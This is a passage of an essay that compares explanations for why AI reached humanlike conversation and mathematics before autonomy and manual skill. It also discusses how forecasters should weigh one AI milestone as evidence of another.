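Erdil then estimates how much computing that learning takes. A brain does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by age thirty, so the total is 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26 operations, at least twenty times as many. Language models also train on far more text than anyone could read. If they learned as efficiently as brains, they should already be better than people at everything. They aren't, so he concludes that brains must learn some things much more efficiently.

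He expects the brain's advantage to be greatest for skills that are both very old and very important for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. He expects a smaller advantage in abstract reasoning, because it is too new, and in communication, because selection for it was weak until human culture developed. Communication is old, but being good at it brought little benefit while everyone else was bad at it.

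The same account explains why people misjudge which tasks AI will master first. Strong selection leaves little variation, so nearly everyone walks about equally well, while one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so they think walking is easy and chess is hard. Erdil predicts that the wider the gap between the median person and the best, given equal practice, the sooner AI should take over the task.

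Erdil's account fits dialogue, mathematics and handling objects, but image recognition and running count against it. Sight and running are both ancient. Sight is also vital, and most people see well, yet recognising objects was one of the first things neural networks did well. Erdil can reply that plentiful data sometimes makes up for a worse way of learning. That is plausible for images, since the network behind the 2012 advance trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. But in that case the supply of data, rather than the age of the skill, determined when neural networks learned to recognise objects.

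### The robot data gap

Text is unusually good training material for conversation because a typed message contains everything the other person receives. By contrast, a video of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard they gripped it.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large model. The largest set of robot recordings that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data. A rough check for text supports the 100,000-year estimate. Someone reading day and night at 240 words a minute would get through about 126 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years, and large language models do train on trillions of words.

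Teleoperation closes the data gap very slowly. Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of work produces eight hours of data. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Goldberg also considered video and simulation as sources of data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot reliably recover exact finger movements from flat images. Simulation works for walking, flying and backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, he suggests pushing a pencil across a table with one finger. The pencil soon swivels away, in a direction that depends on details of the surfaces underneath that are too small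 to see. People curl their fingers around the pencil to keep it from moving away, so they don't need to predict its path.

Running came before handling partly for this reason, since a simulator could supply the missing practice.

Roboticists have disputed both the size of the gap and its importance. Chris Paxton redid the arithmetic in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*:

1. He set a target of 2 trillion tokens (pieces of data), the amount used to train the language model Llama 2, and assumed that a robot collects 10 useful tokens a second.
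2. One robot working without a break would need more than 6,000 years. Allowing for idle and wasted time, he raised this to 70,000.
3. A thousand robots would cut it to 70 years.
4. If each year of robot data could be stretched with ten years' worth of simulation, and that again tenfold with video of people, the time would fall to 0.7 years.

The third step is sound, though Paxton thinks such a fleet would be a billion-dollar project. The fourth is much weaker, as he acknowledges, because it assumes that simulation and video each supply something the other lacks. If the hard part is the contact between gripper and object, both may be of little help, and the estimate stays closer to 70 years.

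It is also unclear whether a robot needs as much data as a language model. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna but also works for string theory, so a better learning method might need far less data. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) found that performance improved faster with scale in robotics than in language tasks. But Goldberg expects robots to need more data than chatbots because their job is more complex. Nobody has trained a robot on enough data to settle this.

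Companies have found faster ways to collect recordings. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, said that robotics was "No Longer Limited By Data". Generalist then had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 a week. By April 2026 it had half a million hours, or about 57 years, from people wearing recording devices as they worked. After training on these recordings and about an hour of robot data per task, its model folded boxes and packed phones with 99% success. Models without the earlier training averaged 19% on such tasks.

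The chip company Nvidia has a million hours (about 114 years) of human demonstrations and has published a tenth of them, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026). If recordings of people count, Goldberg's gap shrank from 100,000-fold to less than 900-fold in fifteen months.

But these recordings mostly leave out what Brooks thought robots needed. O'Shei notes that videos of hands contain no data on touch or joint forces. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a collection that combines touch with vision and movement, but it is only 100 hours long, a ten-thousandth of Nvidia's total. Developers also still act as if they are short of data. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a start-up that pays gig workers to film physical tasks and says its customers include three leading AI labs.

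Training on more recordings of movement has not yet made robots reliable at manual tasks. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real movements, set a record on a simulated test of household tasks with a success rate of 57.6%.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports on a May 2025 event where six roboticists publicly debated whether data would solve their field. Russ Tedrake, arguing for data, described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples and began recovering from its mistakes without anyone programming it to. Aude Billard replied that real-world data is scarce and the variety of tasks endless, so adding data without some underlying structure would produce brittle robots. Tedrake thought robots would probably need both data and models of physics.

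### Cheap checking and repetition

Reinforcement learning works best when scores are cheap and reliable and a system can make millions of attempts.

Mathematics meets these conditions very well, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). A computer can check every step of a proof that long, though no person could read it closely.

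AI has helped less with the parts of mathematics that lack a checker. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive with AI, although it can often do hours of work in minutes. The rest of the job includes thinking of theorems worth proving and making the result clear. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves.

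Running also fits this explanation, because a simulator scores each attempt automatically. In image recognition, a program can score each answer by checking it against the photograph's label. Handling objects is much slower to practise. After each attempt at folding a shirt, a person or another AI model has to judge whether the folding is neat, and somebody has to crumple the shirt again. If a glass breaks during practice, it can't be reused.

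Dialogue is hard to evaluate because no automatic test can determine whether a reply sounds human, and human raters are slow. Next-word training avoided this problem by using existing text, in which the word that actually comes next serves as the correct answer. Feedback for dialogue was therefore easy to get only because the data already existed.

That kind of feedback is also dense. A thousand words of text give a model about a thousand corrections. An agent that takes a thousand steps to repair a program may get only a pass or fail at the end, with no indication of which steps were good. As tasks get longer, each score takes longer to obtain and gives less information about any one step.

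### Tolerance of error

In the same interview, Goldberg compares jobs by how much harm a small mistake does. A warehouse can tolerate dropping 1% of its packages, but a driver cannot make errors at that rate, and a surgeon has even less room for error. By this measure, conversation is closer to sorting packages. A dull reply does little harm, and a typo may even make a machine seem more human, whereas a robot that misjudges the position of a wine glass may break it.

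Mathematics doesn't fit the simple version of this explanation, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. AI still succeeds at it because a failed attempt wastes only computing time and a checker can catch the error before anyone relies on the proof. Success seems to depend mainly on whether errors can be caught and undone easily. A coding agent can restore yesterday's version of a file, but it can't take back an email to a customer. Robots learning to run benefit in the same way as AI doing mathematics, because most of their falls happen in simulation.

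Low tolerance delays everyday use more than it delays a first demonstration. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that robots pick items in real warehouses with more than 99% reliability because the surroundings are stable and the task is simple. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on a set of harder household challenges. A robot that fails half the time would frustrate even a very forgiving owner, so its main problem is still a lack of skill. Owners can be more forgiving about speed, since, as Rivière and Denain point out, a robot working while nobody is home could take five times as long as a person and still be useful.

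### Research attention and money

Language models now get far more money than robots. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Generalist, one of the better-funded robotics start-ups, had raised a little over $500 million in total by June, according to Sacra.

The gap in computing was much smaller before language models succeeded. In 2019 OpenAI trained both GPT-2 and a robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's cube. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training the hand took a little under half as much computing as training GPT-2, not counting the computing used to run the simulations. By 2025 GPT-4.5 had used about 100,000 times as much computing as GPT-2. Much of the spending on computing therefore came after the early results in language, and it then sped up later progress.

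Robot developers could presumably have spent more on computing if they had known how to use it. Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects typically train with about 1% of the computing used for leading models in other fields. Many of the strongest robot models come from labs that also build those much larger models, so Epoch AI suspects that scarce data and hardware limits hold them back more than unwillingness to pay.

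Better language models don't automatically improve robots. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) explains that small models already read commands and identify objects well enough, so a new leading model seldom improves a robot, though a much more capable one might.

Image recognition is the best evidence that a field can make progress before it attracts large investment. The network behind the 2012 advance was trained on two graphics cards made for video games.

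### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan fact-checked Moravec's paradox and concluded that there was no real pattern to explain. He argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and that researchers ignore most of the tasks that would contradict it. These include tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script.

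Looking only at tasks on which people and machines differ could create a false pattern. In a made-up set of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. Across the whole set, how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for machines. But if we leave out the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines.

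This is a good objection to the paradox as a slogan, and predicting stock prices is also a problem for Erdil's version. His rule suggests that machines should master it early, because evolution never selected for this new skill and results vary enormously between investors. But Erdil treats his rule as one signal among several and doesn't claim that everything hard for people is easy for machines. He also used the rule to make predictions, so Narayanan's stronger claim that the paradox predicts nothing can be checked.

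In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate four kinds of work relatively early: abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no manual skill, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. In management, he expected AI to assist people more than replace them. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate. Two years later his order looks right for mathematics and software, and the manual jobs have taken longer, as he expected. By contrast, the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected AI to do original mathematics nearly four decades after it learned to fold laundry.

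Erdil's success is less impressive than it looks, though, because extending the existing trend would have given much the same list. A week before his article, OpenAI had announced o3, which made large gains in difficult mathematics and programming. He also expected any job that makes high demands on perception and movement to be difficult to automate, although Waymo's driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers. His predictions are some evidence that the evolutionary account is useful, but they don't distinguish it from the explanations based on data and feedback, which also imply that software is easier to automate than plumbing.

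Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. He argues that they have succeeded in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, while open-ended work such as law and scientific research remains unsolved. He suspects that "abstract reasoning" may not be a separate skill, and that a lack of ways to check their answers may be holding machines back.

Mathematical results from 2026 count against part of this explanation, because they show that AI reasoning is no longer confined to small, chess-like problems, at least where a proof can be checked. The rules of proof are fixed, but the search for a proof can go in countless directions, and nobody had found one for the Riemann hypothesis in more than 160 years. In August, Schneier and Rafi (2026) still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*. The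 Riemann proof came less than three months later.

However, the results support Narayanan's point about checking. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, adds that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier attempts. The results therefore don't show how well AI can choose its own questions, or argue a legal case when no program can mark the answer, and Narayanan may still be right about these tasks.

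### Conversation before autonomy

The table compares the five explanations with what happened. "Partly" means that an explanation works only in combination with another or accounts for only some of the timing.

| Case | Evolution | Data | Feedback | Tolerance of error | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dialogue | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
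| Mathematics | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Long software tasks | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Running | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Handling objects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The feedback explanation fits best, but partly because it is applied in hindsight. After AI succeeds at a task, people can easily find something that served as a score, but it is much harder to predict which tasks will have a good one.

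A shortage of money can't explain why GPT-4 was so much better at conversation than at autonomous work. The same network, with the same training budget, nearly passed for human in conversation but had a time horizon of only about five minutes. Money might help explain the delay in robotics, where budgets were smaller.

The explanations based on feedback and tolerance of error apply to the delays in both autonomy and physical skill. Long office tasks and household chores both give a learner little feedback on how well it did, and an uncorrected mistake in either can spoil the result.

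A lack of training data explains well why robotics lagged behind conversation, but only partly explains why autonomy did. Published text seldom includes the failed attempts behind finished work, but computers could record them because most of that work happens on a screen. Engineers still need better sensors to record touch.

The evolutionary explanation accounts only for the delay in robotics. Erdil put software engineering in the same early group as language, and the ages of the two skills don't explain why AI became able to complete week-long programming tasks twenty months after GPT-4.5 passed for human. He attributes such delays to a shortage of good training data.

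## What the order of milestones can tell a forecaster

A forecaster who learns that machines can now do A might draw one of three conclusions about another capability, B. If A requires B, machines must already be able to do B. For example, a machine that multiplies by repeated addition can add. If A is only an indicator of B, B has become more likely but may still be missing, as when a child who reads early later does badly at school. Third, the forecaster might conclude that B will follow A after a known delay, as apples follow blossom.

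A single machine that has ability A without ability B is enough to refute the claim that A requires B. GPT-4.5 is a counterexample to the claim that humanlike conversation requires autonomy or physical skill. To judge whether A is a good indicator of B, a forecaster needs to know how often A occurs with B and how often without it. To claim that B follows A after a known delay, the forecaster needs several past cases in which the wait was about the same.

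Humanlike conversation has not preceded other milestones by a regular interval. After GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in March 2025, agents took about eleven months to reach day-long software tasks, and a robot took thirteen months to beat the human half-marathon record. Paid driverless taxis had arrived more than four years before GPT-4.5 passed. Delays are more regular within one kind of task. At METR's long-run rate, the length of software tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months, so eight-hour tasks should follow one-hour tasks by about 21 months. Growth sped up and the wait was closer to a year, but that is still a much better forecast than anyone could have made from conversation.

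### Guttman scales

On some tests, someone who passes a hard item can nearly always pass the easier ones too. The sociologist Louis Guttman described an ideal version in the 1940s, now called a Guttman scale, in which anyone who passes one item also passes every easier item. Suppose a test consists of an addition, a long multiplication, a division of fractions and a quadratic equation, in order of difficulty. There are 16 possible patterns of passes and failures, but a perfect scale allows only five: none right, the easiest one right, the easiest two, the easiest three, or all four. You can therefore tell from a score of three which problems the person got right.

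Everyday human abilities come fairly close to this. The table compares typical people with the leading language models of mid-2025, listing the items in order of how hard people find them.

| | Load a dishwasher | Chat for five minutes | Do a day's office work alone | Win gold at a mathematics olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-year-old | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Office worker | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
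| Olympiad winner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language models, mid-2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

People fit the scale because they have similar brains and bodies and learn things in much the same order. An employer can safely assume that a mathematician can pick up a cup because nearly everyone can, even though mathematics doesn't depend on it. People who expected a machine that could converse to have the other human abilities were applying a scale that worked well for humans.

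Machines depart from the human order of difficulty even within a single subject. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) describes a test built from pairs of questions, one a harder version of the other, and gives cases in which GPT-4 solved only the harder one. In a set of word puzzles, more than 80% of human solvers found words such as "data" and "papa", while language models missed them more than 92% of the time, even though the words were in their vocabulary (*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2025). Puzzle difficulty also matched more closely between models than between any model and people, although the study measured the two kinds of match somewhat differently.

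So machines may have their own order of abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems and finds much the same ranking in each. Language, social cognition and memory for facts are among the strongest, and planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects are among the weakest. A forecaster could learn that order from past systems and apply it to the next one, at least while developers keep building systems in a similar way.

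### Language and thought

People can also have language without other abilities, or the reverse, though usually only after an injury. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence. A brain network, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language that often follows a stroke, can still play chess, calculate and handle complicated social situations.

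The aphasia cases refute the idea that thinking needs language. They cannot show whether language needs thinking, which is the question that matters for judging a chatbot, because these patients have lost their language. Brain scans help a little more, since they suggest that separate parts of the brain handle sentences. But the people scanned could also think, so it took language models to test whether fluent language can exist with much weaker reasoning.

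Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of language skill. Formal competence is knowing a language's rules and patterns, for example that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though "bedroom" is nearer the verb. Functional competence is using language to get things done in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge, social understanding and a grasp of the situation. They judged that language models had nearly reached human level in formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. GPT-2's answer about the meaning of life was grammatical but included the phrase "everything about being with people", which means very little.

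Passing for human takes both grammar and reasoning. GPT-2 wrote grammatical English in 2019, six years before a model passed the three-party test, and in between models learned a great deal about facts, people and situations. Conversation is therefore better evidence of reasoning than grammar is. The researchers' warning against assuming that anything good at language is good at thought still applies, but it is less useful now that models prove difficult theorems. The larger gap in 2026 is between solving a problem on request and finishing a long job, and the brain evidence gave no basis for predicting how long that gap would last.

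### The common factor in benchmark scores

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this with a general factor, a single number per person that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible, typically 40% to 60%. If AI models have a strong general factor too, success on one test should help predict success on others.

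They do have one, although its size depends on the tests and models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | 39 in its index | About half |

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, concluded that the scores are better described as achievement than as intelligence, like those of a student who has studied everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) interprets the same pattern less flatteringly, as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

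Part of the factor comes from time, because later models are usually better at everything, which makes any two tests look related. When Krakauer (2026) removed this trend in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, his figure fell from 90% to 77%, still above the human range. On a set of four tests, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models appeared in late 2024. He takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. But the later group contained only four models, so the drop is suggestive at best.

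Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the second-largest component of benchmark scores is associated with doing well on agentic tasks and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. The article describes two possible explanations for the largest component, general capability. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves everything, while in a "contingent" world the abilities are unrelated but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

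A jump in mathematics gives a forecaster reason to expect better performance on tasks nobody has trained for if we live in the deep world, but progress only where developers are spending money if we live in the contingent one. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent world, as the article acknowledges, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics along the way.

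Even if a single general factor explained all the variation in models' scores, reaching one milestone would not prove that another had been reached. Suppose three successive models score 60, 75 and 90 on conversation and 5, 10 and 15 on household chores. The scores are perfectly correlated, but the third model is still bad at chores. Correlation shows how the models compare with each other, not whether any of them is good enough to reach a milestone. These studies also used only tests that run on a computer. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 within a category, but none of the categories covered using a robot's hands.

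### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Surveys can show how well experts foresaw the order. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked experts to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones, six of which cover writing, programming, mathematics and physical skill.

| Milestone | Forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | Not by December 2026 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | About 2021 |
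| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not by December 2026 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | About 2022 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2028 | April 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Late 2025 |

OpenAI's Codex could write short sorting programs in 2021, and ChatGPT could produce a good school essay by the end of 2022. The milestone for the Putnam math competition was reached when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, well above the best human entrant. The date for the running milestone is based on the Beijing half-marathon.

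Comparing the forecast order with the actual order means checking, for each pair of milestones, whether the one forecast to come first did. The six milestones make 15 pairs. Laundry and LEGO are unmet, so they count as later than the other four, which have been met. Nobody yet knows which of the two will come first, so that pair drops out, leaving 14.

The forecasts put 6 of the 14 pairs in the right order and 8 in the wrong order, slightly worse than chance. Four of the wrong pairs involve laundry and three involve LEGO. The eighth is the Putnam and the race. The researchers expected the Putnam 22 years after the race, but it came a few months before.

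Leaving out the unmet milestones would greatly improve the forecasters' score, to 5 of 6 pairs right, but it would also remove exactly the forecasts that turned out too early. A fairer reading is that they understood the order of tasks done on a screen, since they ordered programming, essays and the Putnam correctly, but badly misjudged where tasks that need manual skill belong in that order. Six milestones are very few, and a different six would give a different score. Some of the forecast gaps were also tiny. The survey put Python only 0.2 years ahead of LEGO, so the forecasters deserve little credit for getting that pair right.

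The experts did better in a broader check by Levermore (2023), who scored their forecasts as of March 2023 using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The experts got 0.21. They had expected 9 milestones by then, and Levermore judged that 10 had happened. When he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, according to AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He shuffled them only once, and deciding whether a milestone had been met took some judgment, but the result suggests that the experts knew something about which milestones AI would reach first. He also found that progress had been faster than forecast in text generation and programming, and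 slower in robotics and game playing.

Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the number of milestones reached by January 2022 was consistent with the 2016 forecasts. Forecasters can predict this number correctly and still be wrong about which milestones will be reached.

### How far one milestone should move a forecast

Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much an indicator should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 pictures 100 future machines and expects 20 of them to be able to do a week's office work alone, a prior probability of 20%. She then learns that one of the machines, picked at random, has passed for human in conversation.

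Suppose she believes that 90% of the machines with autonomy would pass, but only 10% of those without it. Then 18 of the 20 autonomous machines pass, and so do 8 of the other 80. Of the 26 that pass, 18 are autonomous, so her probability that a machine that passes is autonomous rises to about 69%.

Now suppose she believes that 60% of the machines without autonomy would also pass. Then 48 of those 80 pass, along with the same 18 autonomous ones, and her probability rises only to 18 in 66, or about 27%.

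These numbers are all invented, but they show where the disagreement about conversation lies. Both versions of the forecaster agree that an autonomous machine would probably talk well, but they differ over how often a machine *without* autonomy would. The quick-probe assumption that Dennett defended in effect sets that figure near zero for many intelligent abilities. If it were exactly zero, the answer would be 100%, which is the prerequisite inference again. Before language models, nobody had seen a machine converse well, so people had little evidence except other people. GPT-4.5, LLaMa and GPT-5 have since passed five-minute or fifteen-minute tests without being able to work alone for a week, which is good reason to set the figure at something like 60% or more.

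A harder test can be better evidence of autonomy even though fewer machines pass it. If half of autonomous machines and 10% of the rest would pass two hours of determined questioning, a pass would raise the probability that a machine is autonomous from 20% to about 56%. The rules of the Kurzweil and Kapor bet are closer to this kind of test than the 2025 experiments were.

Several weak indicators can add up, but only if they are independent. An indicator that is 1.5 times as likely with autonomy as without it, as in the second example, raises a 20% probability to 27%. Five independent indicators of that strength would raise it from 20% to about 66%. AI benchmark scores share a strong common factor, so they are far from independent, and a forecaster who treats five record scores as five separate pieces of evidence will be much too confident.

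Researchers seem to have revised their forecasts unevenly in response to ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after its release, which both repeated 32 milestones from 2016. The forecasts for 21 milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of only one year, yet the date for human-level AI moved thirteen years earlier. It is hard to see why human-level AI should arrive so much sooner when many of the abilities it includes should not.

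### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

Some scholars think the evidence already justifies a much larger conclusion. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, answer yes. The four authors work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. (Leon Bergen, one of them, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments.)

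Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their argument as a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next includes gold-medal olympiad results and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because few humans achieve it. They conclude that language models have reached the first two tiers, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

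They exclude physical skill from the requirements for intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. People would also call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. They also exclude autonomy, comparing a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked.

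Philosophers replied within hours in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then treats the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the definition already includes it. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them, and that the Oracle comparison answered this too quickly. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and considers the question itself a bigger problem than the answer.

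Tim Maudlin's comment is the most useful one for forecasting. He notes that a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but that judgment would be much less reliable if many people were making convincing imitation apples. Likewise, when we infer intelligence from what someone says, part of our evidence is that the speaker is human. Many people will dispute Maudlin's conclusion about whether machines are intelligent, but his point holds for particular abilities regardless. A listener can be almost certain that a fluent stranger on the telephone can make a sandwich, mainly because the stranger is a person.

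In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus criticize the use of benchmarks, arguing that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar surroundings and that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. They cite a comparison in which language models often rated news sources much as people did, but remained confident when the evidence was thin and the human judges were more cautious. A forecaster should take such differences seriously, because two systems that agree on a test may behave differently when conditions change.

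Some of their evidence soon went out of date. They wrote early in 2026 that models struggled with long tasks, and that AI's successes in mathematics came mostly from recombining existing techniques, sometimes on problems that were merely obscure. By November, agents could finish some week-long software tasks and, as Pagel reported, a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their complaint that people still have to set the tasks and check the results has held up better.

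Settling the dispute over the word "intelligence" would do little to help forecasters predict when the other capabilities will arrive. Chen and colleagues set aside autonomy and physical skill in reaching their conclusion, so even someone who fully accepts it learns nothing about when to expect either.

### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI shared with its staff five levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them, from lowest to highest, as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. PYMNTS reports that the company placed itself at the first level and thought it was close to the second, at which AI could solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate. Agents, at the third level, would act for a user over several days.

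Chatbots already existed when they were ranked lowest, so only the order of the other four levels was a forecast. Reasoning came next, with the models of late 2024 and 2025. After that the order is less clear. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős, which surely counts as aiding invention, the fourth level. Reports that agents could finish some week-long tasks came about six months later. AI was thus doing fourth-level work while it was still unreliable at the third level.

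The ladder is still more realistic than the belief that conversation comes last, and it is a reasonable guide to what OpenAI was trying to build. However, it does not include physical skill. A company can also reach the levels in the order it predicted because it worked on them in that order. The sequence would then reflect the company's plans more than which abilities depend on which.

### Measuring each capability directly

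If the order of milestones is hard to predict, a forecaster can measure the capability she cares about instead of inferring it from another. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from the early days of GPT-4, argues for this with examples of proxies, which are tests that stand in for something harder to check. Chess was a proxy for reasoning, and the bar exam was a proxy for practising law. Machines did well at both tests long before they could do what the tests stood for, partly because a chessboard or an exam booklet contains all the information needed to choose a move or answer a question.

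The essay asks for milestones that are clearly defined, matter in the real world, directly measure what they are meant to measure and can't be met by silly solutions. Its example of a silly solution is Racter, a program that "wrote" a published book in 1984, which had little appeal beyond having been written by a program. One set of proposed milestones is completing software projects that would take a skilled programmer an hour, a day or a month, which is similar to how METR later measured them. Another proposed milestone is walking into a random house and doing the laundry.

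Only two proposals, the Putnam mathematics exam and the laundry, seemed to meet every condition. AI has since done the Putnam but not the laundry. The Putnam is a clear test, but a forecaster can infer little from it about AI's ability to do laundry.

Real work is also hard to use as a measure of progress, because it changes as AI improves. If agents fix all the easy faults in a program, only the hard ones stay on the list, and the share that agents can fix remains near zero however good they become. Fixed collections of tasks avoid this problem, but the answers can leak into training data. Direct measurement also shows only what machines can do today, so a forecaster has to extend a trend to predict a date. This worked reasonably well for software tasks but is much harder for chores, because few developers report comparable figures from one year to the next.

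### Moving the goalposts

People who decide that a test never meant much only after a machine has passed it can be accused of moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that chess became much less important in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes the usual cycle: someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a program passes it, people understand how the program works, and they conclude that the test did not require intelligence after all.

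Sometimes a forecaster is right to conclude that passing for human is weaker evidence of autonomy than she thought. If she believed that only 10% of non-autonomous machines could pass, and then met several that did, she should raise the figure. She should also acknowledge the change and, in fairness, apply the new figure to the next machine whether or not she likes the result.

Dates help to show who has changed their standard for passing the Turing test. Harnad's version, a lifetime of letters, and Kurzweil and Kapor's, with two-hour interviews, both date from 2002 or earlier, so anyone who still insists on one of them hasn't changed their standard. Someone who accepted a five-minute test in 2020 but wanted a two-hour one in 2025 should explain why.

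People can also change a standard to make it easier for AI to meet. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse the other side of doing this by replacing flexible competence in new surroundings with high scores on familiar tests. The charge is partly fair, although Chen and colleagues state their definition openly, so readers can easily see what it leaves out.

### The opposite mistake

GPT-4.5 could converse fluently but could not work alone or fold a shirt. This showed that fluent conversation doesn't imply autonomy or physical skill, but it was not evidence that those capabilities were decades away.

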